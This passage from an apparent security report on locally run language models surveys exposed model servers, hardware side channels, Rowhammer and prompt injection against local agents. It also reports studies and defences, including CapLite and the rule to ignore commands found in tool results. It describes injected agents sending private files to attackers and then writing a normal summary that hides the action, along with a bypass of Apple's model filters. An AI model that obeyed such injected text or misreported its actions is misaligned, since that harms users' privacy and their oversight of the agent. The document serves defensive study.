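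The marker was harmless, so the demonstration doesn't show how reliably the agent would have followed a harmful instruction. The researchers tested the full attack on macOS with Firefox, and other browsers may behave differently. Nobody had reported a real attack by 25 August 2026, according to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026).

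Accounts of the fix differ. Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 fixed the problem on macOS and Linux, and that Windows had only a warning. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's security notice lists Linux versions up to 0.0.25 as affected but also names 0.0.25 as the version with the fix. The article advises checking that the installed code contains NVIDIA's correction instead of relying on the version number. NVIDIA's severity score of 8.1 is based on an attacker on a neighbouring network and no action by the user, which describes someone on the same office or home network who could connect to the open port without a web page.

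NVIDIA's earlier guide, *Use a Local Inference Server*, had NemoClaw set Ollama to listen on 0.0.0.0 on Windows, but the current one, *Set Up Ollama*, keeps it on 127.0.0.1. NemoClaw also sends Ollama a test request with an untrusted name in the Host header and won't use a Windows copy that accepts the request. On Linux and macOS, containers connect through a proxy that passes requests to Ollama only if they include a secret token.

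These changes protect only NemoClaw users. Anyone who sets Ollama to listen on 0.0.0.0 for another reason also turns off the Host check. The Hacker News found that Ollama's page on NemoClaw recommended that setting for containers and for Linux running inside Windows.

### Settings that close each route

The table lists the settings that matter most for someone who runs Ollama or llama-server at home or on a rented server.

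| Route | What closes it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection to Ollama | Keep OLLAMA_HOST at 127.0.0.1 and the desktop app's network switch off | Other programs on the same computer can still use the model |
| Port published by Docker | Publish the port to 127.0.0.1 only | Before Docker 28.0.0, machines on the same local network can still connect |
| Web page that uses DNS rebinding | Keep Ollama on 127.0.0.1, so that it checks the Host header | Websites that the owner has added to Ollama's list of allowed origins |
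| Bleeding Llama | Install Ollama 0.17.1 or later | Flaws found since then |
| llama-server's idle flaws | Leave the idle option off, or confirm that the installed version has the fix | The other llama.cpp flaws |
| Strangers using the owner's cloud account | Set OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD to 1 | Local models, if the port is still open |

Ollama's list of allowed origins sets which websites' scripts may use it from the browser. ObjectGraph's guide shows how to allow either particular sites or all of them. If the owner allows all sites, any web page can use the model without DNS rebinding. Listing only the sites that need access avoids this.

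An owner who wants to use the model from elsewhere has to let requests in, but can control who sends them. A virtual private network, which connects the owner's devices over a private network, does this without opening Ollama's port to the public. A proxy with a login and an encrypted connection also works. Ollama's documentation gives examples for the web server nginx and for two tunnel services, ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel, but none includes a login. The examples also rewrite the Host header of each request to "localhost", so Ollama's check accepts requests from anywhere. Cornelißen advises owners to add the login themselves.

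Limiting a server's outgoing connections helps even if an intruder gets in. A server that can connect only to the model libraries its owner uses can't download a model from an attacker's address.

Owners can test their settings by trying to load the model list from another network, such as a phone's mobile connection with Wi-Fi off. If the list loads, even with no models in it, the service is open to the internet. If it doesn't load, the service may still be open at an IPv6 address, on another port or through a forgotten tunnel.

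## Who can read or disturb a model while it is running?

Even when a model's server is closed to the network, other programs on the same computer can attack the model, and so can someone who can hold a sensor against the machine. These attackers can read what the model's program saves, pick up traces of the computation, or change the numbers in memory.

### Saved conversations and screen histories

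The easiest way to learn what someone asked a local model is usually to read it after a program has saved it. Other programs in the same user account can normally open chats saved by LM Studio and Jan. Ollama's command-line program also keeps a history of typed prompts, unless the user turns this off with the OLLAMA_NOHISTORY setting.

Programs that answer questions about a user's documents keep an index as well. It stores passages from the documents, each with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. A thief who copies the index may get passages from documents that the user has since deleted. Storing only the embeddings would not fully solve this. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that turned sentence embeddings back into text.

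Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in May 2024, takes a screenshot every few seconds and uses models on the device to make the contents searchable. The first test version kept the extracted text in an ordinary database in the user's folder. Security researchers showed that malware could copy the database even if the disk was encrypted.

Microsoft postponed the release and redesigned Recall, which is now off until the user turns it on. Recall encrypts the pictures and the database, and decrypts them only in an isolated part of memory after the user signs in with a face, fingerprint or PIN. Malware can no longer copy a readable database, but it could still try to capture what Recall displays once the user has unlocked it. LM Studio's plain JSON files have no comparable protection.

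Credential-stealing malware already takes files from AI assistants. In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock reported an infection in which such malware had copied the configuration files of the agent OpenClaw, including an access token and cryptographic keys. The malware apparently had no special code for OpenClaw and took the files in a general search for files likely to contain secrets. Such a search could also pick up chat histories.

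### How a shared model file gives away words

Even if the program saves nothing, the computation may still reveal the conversation. A language model stores an embedding for each token in its vocabulary as a row in a large table, and it fetches that row each time it reads the token. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *I Know What You Said* that another program can work out which rows the model fetched, and so which words it read.

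The attack depends on a shortcut that saves memory. Runtimes such as llama.cpp map the model file into memory instead of making a private copy. If a second program maps the same file, the operating system lets both use the same physical memory. The spy program can't see what the model reads, but it can check whether a row is in the processor's cache:

1. The spy removes the row from the cache.
2. It waits briefly while the model runs.
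3. It reads the row and measures how long this takes. A fast read means that the row is back in the cache, probably because the model has just used it.

The spy repeats this for the whole vocabulary. It needs no administrator rights and sends nothing to the model, but the user has to install it, and it must be able to open the model file.

The model produces an answer one word at a time, so the spy sees those words in order. But the model reads a prompt in large batches, which jumbles the order in which the spy sees its words. Some words are also missing, and others are false readings. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned two language models to repair the text. One uses the regular timing of the answer's words to remove false words and fill gaps, and the other uses the recovered answer to put the prompt's words into a likely order. They trained both on artificial readings made from public text,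 so an attacker doesn't need recordings from the victim's computer.

The main test used five models on a PC with an Intel Core i9-13900K processor and an NVIDIA RTX 3060 graphics card. Compared letter by letter with the originals, the recovered answers were 94.8% similar on average, and the recovered prompts were 82.7% similar. For a set of long prompts, which averaged 180 to 209 tokens depending on the model, the similarity was only 32 to 34%.

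Gao and colleagues also report that the attack succeeded on 99.9% of prompts, counting a success when the recovered prompt was close enough in meaning to the original. They based the threshold on a survey of 100 people. In a separate test, they withheld the cache readings of the prompt and had their model guess the prompt from the recovered answer alone. It still succeeded 95.8% of the time, compared with 99.7% with the readings. Answers often repeat the question, so the topic is easy to guess. The cache readings mainly improved the wording, raising its similarity to the original from 55.2% to 76.2%.

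In smaller tests with 20 samples, the attack worked on all ten runtimes tested, including Ollama and LM Studio, when the model ran entirely on the main processor. With a graphics card, it worked on nine. It failed on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which looked up the embeddings on the graphics card, where the lookups can't be observed through the main processor's cache. The other nine looked them up on the main processor even when the graphics card did most of the other computation.

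All three processors in the hardware comparison were Intel desktop chips, so the results offer little evidence about phones or Apple computers. The attack also takes considerable skill. On recent Intel chips, the standard method produced over 5.6 million false readings a second because the processor was loading rows in advance, so the researchers had to change how their program stored the rows' addresses. Alhalawani and colleagues report that another cache attack, by Adiletta and Sunar, recovered up to 40% of English text.

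### What stays behind in graphics memory

A graphics processor has a small, fast area called local memory, where programs keep values they are working on. Some chips did not clear this memory before another program used it, so that program could read what the previous one had left. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes how to recover a language model's answers this way. The attacker needs a program on the same computer that can run its own calculations on the graphics processor, as ordinary apps usually can.

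To choose each token, a language model multiplies a short list of numbers by a large table of weights. In the demonstration, the list took up about 4 kilobytes and fitted into local memory. The table, at about 128 megabytes, did not fit, but an attacker can download it if the model is open-weight. The attacker first identifies the model from fragments of its weights, then steals the list for each token and repeats the multiplication to recover the token. The attack requires no training, but the attacker must be able to recognise the list among the other data left in local memory.

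Trail of Bits ran a model with 7 billion weights on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. About 181 megabytes leaked during each query. The recovered text was readable, but some words were repeated, missing or wrong. In one case "Facebook" appeared where the model had written something else. Trail of Bits gives no accuracy rate. It replaced llama.cpp's code for this multiplication with its own version, which made the list easier to steal. It says a more complicated attack would work on the original code, but did not demonstrate one.

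Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the leak on chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google found it on some chips from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their chips were not affected, and the tests found no leak on Intel's. On phones, a malicious app had to run beside the target app or come to the foreground quickly after it, because it could not read the leaked data from the background while the target app was in use. Web pages could not use the attack because browsers clear this memory first.

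By January 2024, Apple had confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still leaked GPU memory. Qualcomm had patched some devices, and Imagination had released a fix to its customers. AMD's security notice *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, lists a June 2025 Windows driver for the RX 7000 series and gives October 2025 as the target for the RX 5000 and 6000 series. The drivers add a protected mode that is off by default, so someone who has installed the update may still be exposed until an administrator turns it on.

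A graphics card's main memory, which is much larger than its local memory, can also leak data. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* describes a later flaw in the company's Linux drivers that let one program read data another had left in main memory. Linux has included a fix since version 6.10.

### Listening to the processor

An attacker with physical access may not need to run any software on the device, because a processor's electromagnetic emissions depend partly on the numbers it handles. Alhalawani and colleagues recorded these emissions from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, while it ran a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights. They focused on the same final multiplication that LeftoverLocals exploits. They turned each recording into an image of the signal's strength at each frequency over time, then trained an image classifier to recognise the word from it.

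The attacker has to collect the training recordings in advance on a similar device. The researchers made 120,750 recordings for 50 words related to health and privacy, and used about 70% of them to train the classifier. It identified the right word 97.2% of the time, or 89.0% with 250 training recordings per word.

Real conversations use more than 50 words, so in a second version of the attack, the researchers trained a network to predict the short list of numbers that goes into the final multiplication, then used the public weights to rank all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. For words in the training set, the correct word ranked first in 94.3% of recordings. For 25 words not in the training set, the best version ranked the correct word in the top 100 in 67% of recordings, but almost never in the top five. The attacker may still learn the subject from wrong guesses. When the hidden word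 was "clinic", an earlier version of the attack suggested "doctor" and "patient".

The evidence on prompts is weaker. The researchers report recovering the right keyword from 88.7% of 1,024 prompts, but the example prompts all told the model to say "hello" and one other word. Recovering that one word is much easier than recovering a paragraph about someone's symptoms, which the researchers did not attempt.

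Laboratory conditions also made the attack easier. The researchers placed the probe on the underside of the circuit board, directly below the processor, and used a laboratory oscilloscope. They fixed the processor's speed and had the Raspberry Pi signal the start of each multiplication. They suggest that, without that signal, an attacker could find the start from the repeating pattern in the recording. The test recordings came from the same collection as the training recordings, so accuracy may be lower on another device or another day. The researchers did not test models running on a graphics processor.

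Someone who can get a probe close enough for an electromagnetic attack could often take the storage card instead. The attack makes more sense if the storage is encrypted or the attacker needs to go unnoticed.

### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can also change the weights while the model runs, without touching the stored file. Computer memory stores bits in rows, each as a small electric charge. In an attack called Rowhammer, the attacker reads one row over and over, which can drain charge from neighbouring rows until a bit flips between 0 and 1.

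The effect on a model depends on which bit changes. A common 16-bit format represents a positive number as

value = 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

where *e* is a 5-bit exponent and *m* is a 10-bit fraction. For 0.5, *e* is 14, or 01110 in binary, and *m* is 0. Flipping the first bit of the exponent gives 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping the last bit of the fraction would change 0.5 only to about 0.5005. One weight of 32,768 can overwhelm all the others in the same calculation.

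Quantisation limits the damage to a single weight, since flipping one bit of a 4-bit number can move it by at most eight steps. But the scale factor for a block of weights may be a 16-bit number, and a flip there can corrupt the whole block.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The card's protection against Rowhammer tracks up to 16 heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours, so they read 17 or more rows at once to overload the tracking. Flipping a nearby bit took at least 12,300 reads of one row before the next refresh.

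They found only eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they tested, and tried four of them on five image classifiers. Two hit the top exponent bit and reduced one classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. The other two hit the fraction and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attack on each classifier took about 30 minutes and up to 50 attempts, since the attacker had to place the victim's weights over a faulty bit. It also relied on software that reassigns freed memory directly to the next program.

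Later attacks produced far more flips. The table gives results with error correction turned off.

| Attack | NVIDIA card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

To overload the tracking, earlier attacks read the decoy rows as often as the rows that did the damage. GPUThor (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reads the damaging rows up to 6.6 times as intensively as GPUHammer did.

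The four later attacks can also take over the whole computer by corrupting the tables the graphics card uses to find each program's memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge need the computer's IOMMU to be off. This hardware limits which parts of main memory a graphics card can reach, and many Ubuntu systems leave it off by default. A third attack works even when it is on, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

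Tom's Hardware reports that GeForge caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a popular gaming card, and that most of 25 tested graphics processors with GDDR6 memory were vulnerable. Cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory resisted the attacks. GPUThor caused no flips on an RTX 4090 or a laptop RTX 3080, though a different pattern of reads might still succeed on these cards.

Models that run on the main processor are not necessarily safe. *TFL* (2026), a paper on bit flips in language models, recounts that an early attack on DDR5, the current type of main memory, worked on only one of ten modules, but a later attack, Phoenix, flipped bits reliably. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) describes an attack on GGUF models in which a program on the victim's computer flips bits at positions where the attacker already knows a flip is harmful.

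All these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the victim's machine. GPUHammer assumes that the attacker and victim share a graphics card, as some cloud customers do. Malware on a home computer can usually edit the model file directly, so Rowhammer is much more useful there for taking over the computer from an account with few rights than for damaging a model.

### Running down the battery

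An attacker can also make a model waste energy by sending inputs that take far more computation than others of the same length. Unusual spellings, for example, break into many more tokens than common words. In *Sponge Examples* (2021), Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues searched for such inputs and increased energy use by a factor of 10 to 200. The effect was much larger on language models than on image classifiers.

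With today's chat models, the simplest method is to make the answer very long. Suppose a laptop draws 40 watts while generating 30 tokens a second. A 300-token answer takes 10 seconds. If a hostile document keeps the model writing until it reaches a limit of 32,768 tokens, the answer takes about 18 minutes and uses about 12 watt-hours, a fifth of a 60-watt-hour battery.

Capping the length of answers prevents most of this, but it also cuts off some long answers that the user wanted. It doesn't help against sponge poisoning, which makes the model use more energy for every token. Users are more likely to notice either attack than a leak, because the device gets hot and responds slowly.

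### What the protections cost

The table lists the main protections, starting with the ones that are easiest for an ordinary user to apply.

| Protection | What it helps against | Cost | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption | A thief reading saved chats and indexes | The owner loses the data if they lose the key | Malware while the device is unlocked |
| Separate user account for the model | Other programs reading chats or the model file | Sharing files between accounts takes more effort | Malware with administrator rights |
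| Private copy of the model in memory | The cache attack | Loading took 17% longer in llama.cpp, and running two or more copies took about 32% more memory | Systems that merge identical memory pages |
| Clearing graphics memory | LeftoverLocals | On AMD cards, programs can no longer use the graphics processor at the same time | Leaks from other kinds of memory |
| Error correction | Single flipped bits | Machine-learning programs ran 3 to 10% slower on an A6000, with about 6.5% less memory | Several flips close together |

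A separate account can protect against both the cache attack and ordinary file theft if other accounts can't open the model file. Gao and colleagues recommend a stricter version, in which the operating system lets only approved programs share the model's memory, but the runtimes they examined did not offer it. An Intel feature gives a program its own part of the cache, but it is mostly limited to server processors.

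NVIDIA recommends error correction against Rowhammer, and this protection was enough until GPUThor. Error correction can repair one wrong bit in each 16 bytes and detect two, but three wrong bits can look like one, so the card "repairs" the wrong bit and keeps running. With error correction turned on, Lin and colleagues could crash an A6000 about once an hour and, after four days of preparation, take over the computer in under two minutes. Error correction still makes the attack much slower, and a sudden rise in corrected errors can warn the owner.

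The runtime could also stop the cache attack by reading every row of the embedding table and keeping only the one it needs, so that it reads the same memory whatever the words are. For the small Llama model in the electromagnetic study, that would mean reading about 263 million numbers per token instead of 2,048. Looking up the row on the graphics card takes much less work and also defeats this attack, although it might allow attacks on the graphics card's own cache.

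Constant access patterns do not hide electromagnetic emissions, which depend on the numbers as well as their location. Alhalawani and colleagues suggest metal shielding, randomizing the order of the multiplications, or mixing random values into the calculation. They did not test any of these, so the overhead for a language model is unknown.

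## What can hostile text or images do to a local model with tools?

An attacker can misuse a local model through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in an email, web page, document or picture that the model reads. The attacker doesn't have to run a program on the computer or hold a sensor against it. The damage depends on what the user has allowed the model to do.

### Why a model follows instructions in a document

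A language model that reads an email may carry out instructions written in it, whereas an ordinary mail program only displays them. The chat template puts markers between the parts of a conversation, but the model computes every token of its answer from all the text together, so a sentence in the email can have the same effect as one from the user.

The program around the model can also attach the wrong markers. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) gave the agent OpenClaw live test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. OpenClaw labelled messages from other members of a group chat as coming from its user. All 15 attacks sent through group chats succeeded with each of the five models tested. One of these models, Claude Opus 4.6, followed only one of 50 attacks sent by email.

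Hostile instructions can also work when a model reads them from an image. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts on 13 models. Some of the agents worked from screenshots, and participants hid instructions in places such as adverts and sidebars. About 3.1% of attempts on these agents succeeded, compared with 4.8% on agents that called tools directly and 2.5% on coding agents.

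### From wrong answers to commands

A model that can only write text can still mislead its user. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed attacks meant to produce a plausible error, such as a workshop announcement with the wrong starting time. They tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model trained to resist prompt injection, with up to three attempts per task. Attacks with a standard set of fixed targets succeeded on 3.2% of tasks, while attacks meant to produce plausible errors succeeded on 36.7%.

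If the model can also read private files, an injection can bring their contents into the answer. The contents stay on the device unless the model has a way to send them out, such as an email account. A chat window that automatically loads pictures from web addresses in the answer can also leak data, because an address can contain the stolen text.

An agent that can run commands gives the attacker the most options. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could run any command on an isolated Linux system. Hidden instructions told them to leak passwords, create administrator accounts or install unverified programs, among other things.

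### One email, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant on their laptop to summarise a new email. The email contains an instruction for the assistant to find the user's tax return and send it to an outside address.

| What happens | Permission that makes the harm possible | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The program adds the email to the model's text | Reading mail from strangers | Summarise only mail from known senders |
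| The model asks for the tax return, and the program opens it | Reading any of the user's files | Give a summarising task access to the email alone |
| The model asks to send the file to the attacker | Sending mail to any address | Allow only addresses that the user typed |
| The program sends the file | Sending without approval | Show the user the real recipient and attachment first |
| The model writes a normal summary that leaves out what it did | Reporting on its own actions | Have the program list every action itself |

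The sender check is weak because an attacker may have taken over a friend's account. Each of the next three checks can keep the file on the laptop, because the program can refuse the model's requests. The last check comes too late to stop the file from leaving, but it lets the user find out that it left.

An attack can succeed without showing in the agent's final answer. In one scenario from the competition, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails. A hidden instruction made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

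### Practising on an identical copy

Prompt injection works in much the same way on local and cloud models, but an attacker who targets an open-weight model can test attacks on an identical copy without any provider seeing them. An attack that works can then reach many people. *AgentCanary* (2026) points out that one poisoned web page can affect every agent that reads it.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Their attack used 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 tries at making a target model call an unrelated, harmless tool. It succeeded in 99 of 100 invented scenarios against each of three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), in 90 against Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 34 against Gemini 4 Argon.

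The attacking agents in that test ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but weaker attackers also did well. Within 150 tries, agents running on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded against the three open-weight models in 91 to 94 scenarios, but never against Gemini 4 Argon. The researchers reached the open-weight models through hosted services, so they did not test small models on home computers.

An attack developed on one model may fail on another. Dziemian and colleagues found that none of the selected attacks that worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the other models. An attacker who develops attacks on a small local model therefore mainly threatens people who run that model or a similarly weak one.

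### Small models compared with cloud models

The most direct comparison is by Nguyen and colleagues, who ran 19 local and cloud models in the same agent program. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five models without tools on writing industrial documents such as safety data sheets. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 35 billion weights on AgentDojo's office, banking, travel and chat tasks. The table gives selected success rates from these tests and from the two with repeated attempts.

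| Test | Open-weight models | Cloud models | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3 4B 10.4%, Gemma 3 27B 13.8%, Llama 3.1 8B 22.0% | Claude Haiku 4.5 8.4%, GPT-5.4 12.6%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview 41.9% | One run per task and attack |
| Watson and colleagues | Mistral 7B 83.8%, Llama 3.1 8B 85.5%, Qwen2.5 7B 89.7% | Claude Sonnet 10.7%, GPT-4o 55.8% | 3,000 trials in total |
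| Xu and colleagues | Gemma 4 E2B 0.6%, Llama 3.1 8B 3.6%, Gemma 4 12B 38.4% | Not tested | 929 runs per model |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Kimi K2 4.8% | Claude Opus 4.5 0.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5% | Share of all attempts, with retries |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Kimi K3 99% | Gemini 4 Argon 34%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 90% | Up to 320 per scenario |

The rates are comparable only within a row. Llama 3.1 8B appears in three rows, with rates of 3.6%, 22.0% and 85.5%, so the choice of test can matter more than the choice of model. Comparisons within a row also have problems. Nguyen and colleagues did not run every model on the same number of attacks, and their AI judge tended to miss successful attacks. Watson and colleagues give the version of Claude Sonnet as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another.

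Small models aren't consistently easier to fool in these results, partly because some are too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. In the AgentDojo test, Qwen3 1.7B followed 6.8% of the attacks but completed only 14.2% of the user's tasks while under attack, whereas Qwen3 32B followed 29.9% and completed 50.7%. A low attack success rate is therefore reassuring only if the model can also complete the user's tasks. Among capable models, the lowest rates are mostly from recent cloud models, especially Claude.

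The agent program also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22.4% succeeded again.

### Apple's built-in model

Local models can have filters too. Apple appears to filter both the input and output of its on-device model. RSAC's *Rotten Apples* describes an attack that got past both filters by combining an optimised string with disguised text. It succeeded on 76 of 100 randomly assembled prompts. Apple learned of the attack in October 2025 and released protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026.

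In the test, researchers tried to make the model produce forbidden text, such as an insult. They did not show that they could steal anything. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* suggests that an attacker might reach health data through a fitness app, depending on what the app lets the model read and do. RSAC had seen no sign of real attackers using the method.

The 76% can't be fairly compared with the rates in the table, because the task and the definition of success were different. RSAC also did not test Google's Gemini Nano or Microsoft's on-device models, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often attacks on them would succeed.

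### Provider filters or private data

It is hard to measure how much protection a cloud provider's filters add. With all of Google's outside defences on, an attack by Kurakin and colleagues succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries. With the defences off, their main attack succeeded against the same model in 99 of 100 scenarios. But the two tests used different tasks, attackers and numbers of tries, so the difference can't be attributed to the filters alone.

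Local users can add a filter, but the free ones may not help much. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, two open models meant to catch harmful chat messages. On tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable, the filters lowered the average attack success rate from 58.2% to about 44%.

For a model that only summarises private documents, the privacy of running locally probably outweighs the loss of the provider's filters. An injection can spoil the summary, but the documents stay on the device if the program has no way to send them out. The case for running locally is weaker for an agent that reads strangers' messages and can also send mail, because one successful injection can make it send a stranger the files that the user wanted to keep from the provider.

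### Attacks on real agents

There is much less evidence of prompt injection against real users of local agents than there is of prompt injection in tests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites ShadowPrompt, a flaw in the Claude browser extension, as confirmation that attackers are exploiting agents. But a flaw doesn't show that anyone exploited it, and Claude runs in the cloud even when its extension is on the user's computer.

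Two cases from 2026 involved real attackers and local agents. The timdedid models used the chat template, and the malware that copied OpenClaw's keys was an ordinary credential stealer, so neither relied on an email or web page. Successful injections may go unreported, because an agent can carry out the injected instruction and then give its user a normal answer.

### Warnings and labels

The easiest defence to add is a standing instruction to ignore commands in files and tool results. On the same vulnerable tasks, Nguyen and colleagues found that this instruction lowered the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. With it, GPT-4o-mini completed 8.6 percentage points more of its ordinary tasks, but Gemma 3 12B completed 16.9 points fewer. Labelling outside text with markers lowered the attack success rate by 32.5 points.

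Warnings help less against someone who can keep trying. From tests on Qwen2.5 1.5B, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) calculates that an attacker with ten attempts would have a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once without a warning and a 99.5% chance with one. The samples were small, and larger models may do better. Kurakin and colleagues also note that Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences in 2025 by adapting their attacks to each one, which raised success rates from nearly zero to over 90%.

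### Limits that the model can't change

A stronger approach lets ordinary code decide which actions to allow. In many such systems, the agent's own model first writes the rules or plan that the code enforces. Xu and colleagues tested four such systems with their 15 open-weight models and found that small models often wrote bad rules or plans. Rules that were too loose let attacks through, and one model's programs for a system called CaMeL failed to run in 68% of cases.

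In their own system, CapLite, code, not the model, controls which actions are allowed. The model plans its actions from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside content. The code then blocks any sending, paying or deleting that is not in the plan, and requires every recipient, amount and web address to appear in the request. If the user asks only for a summary of an email, the plan contains no sending, and nothing in the email can add it.

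| Defence | What the model writes | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.7% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | Rules for tool calls | 4.9% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A map of planned tool calls | 3.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A plan and limits on its details | 1.5% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 0.1% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
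| CapLite | A plan, which fixed rules then check | 0% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CapLite stopped all 13,935 attacks, as well as a smaller number designed specifically against it. But agents that used it completed far fewer tasks than unprotected ones, often because the plan left out a necessary action. It also has to ask the user before replying to an address that appears only in an email. It doesn't control the wording of answers or messages, so an injection can still produce a false summary.

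### Asking the user, and containing the damage

Asking users to approve every action would tire them, and they may start approving requests without reading them. Zhao and colleagues therefore combined a filter with rules that allow routine actions, block some dangerous ones and send others to the user. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this reduced the attack success rate from 27.2% to zero. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the rules sent 8 of 899 tool calls to the user and blocked one. However, the researchers wrote seven of the rules for the same kinds of attack they tested, and they tried the defence with only one model.

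A sandbox limits what a hijacked agent can reach, but doesn't make the model less likely to follow hidden instructions. Nguyen and colleagues ran all their agents in isolated containers, and attacks still succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files and accounts the user gives the agent. It is therefore safer to have one agent read strangers' messages without access to private files, and to use another for work that needs those files.

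Even then, an injection can outlast the conversation if the agent keeps notes for later. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested what happens after an attacker has put false entries in OpenClaw's long-term memory file. The later stage of the attack, in a new session, succeeded 90.8% of the time on average. Someone who suspects an injection should therefore delete the email and also check the agent's saved notes.

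## Which targets are attacked first, and why?

An attacker can send one hostile email to thousands of agents at almost no cost, but recovering words from a processor's emissions takes a probe, an oscilloscope and time beside the machine. Both attacks work in tests. Owners can better judge which attacks they are likely to face by estimating what each would earn the attacker, then checking that estimate against what attackers have done.

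### A way to compare targets

Five factors matter most: the number of targets an attacker can reach (*N*), the chance that an attempt succeeds (*p*), the value of each success (*v*), the cost of each attempt (*c*) and the chance that someone catches the attacker (*q*). If *L* is what the attacker loses when caught and *F* is the one-off cost of preparing, the expected gain is

*G* = *N* × (*p* × *v* − *c* − *q* × *L*) − *F*

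The table compares a scan for open model servers with an electromagnetic attack on one laptop. All the figures are illustrative, although 8,000 is close to the number of open Ollama servers that Rapid7 found.

| Illustrative figures | Scan for open servers | Electromagnetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Targets reached (*N*) | 8,000 | 1 |
| Chance of success (*p*) | 50% | 30% |
| Value per success (*v*) | $5 | $10,000 |
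| Cost per attempt (*c*) | $0.01 | $2,000 |
| Chance of capture per attempt (*q*) | 1 in a million | 5% |
| Loss if caught (*L*) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| One-off cost (*F*) | $500 | $20,000 |
| Expected gain (*G*) | $18,620 | −$24,000 |

Each server is worth only $5, but there are thousands of them and trying one costs almost nothing. The scan would earn $620 even if only 5% of the servers were usable. The electromagnetic attack loses money unless the secret on the laptop is worth more than $90,000. A rival company or an intelligence service might value a secret that highly, so the attack can make sense against a particular person even though it would lose money as a business.

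The formula is least useful when the attacker doesn't want money. A jealous partner, for example, may care about only one device and already live in the house where it's kept.

### Three classes of evidence

An attack counts here as seen in use if someone tried it on a system they had no right to use (including researchers' decoys) or published a malicious file for strangers to download. It counts as shown on a real product if researchers made it work against software, hardware or a released model that people use. It counts as shown only in a laboratory if the researchers built the target themselves or had help that a real attacker would lack.

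| Target | Seen in use | Shown on real products | Shown only in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable model servers | Free use, resale, tampering with models, searches for passwords | Bleeding Llama, llama-server's idle flaws, the web page attack on NemoClaw | – |
| Downloaded files and packages | Pickle files, scripts and chat templates that install or start malware | Altered models in rebuilt phone apps | Backdoors planted through training data, compression or adapters |
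| Content fed to models | Instructions hidden in web pages | Prompt injection against OpenClaw and Apple's model, pictures that fool SafetyCore | Inputs that drain a battery |
| Saved user data | Theft of OpenClaw's keys | Copying the first version of Recall's database | Turning a stolen index back into text |
| Proprietary models | – | Copying models from apps and operating systems | Undoing the disguises used with TEEs |
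| Training data | – | Extracting books and tuning examples from released models | Membership inference, reconstruction from shared updates |
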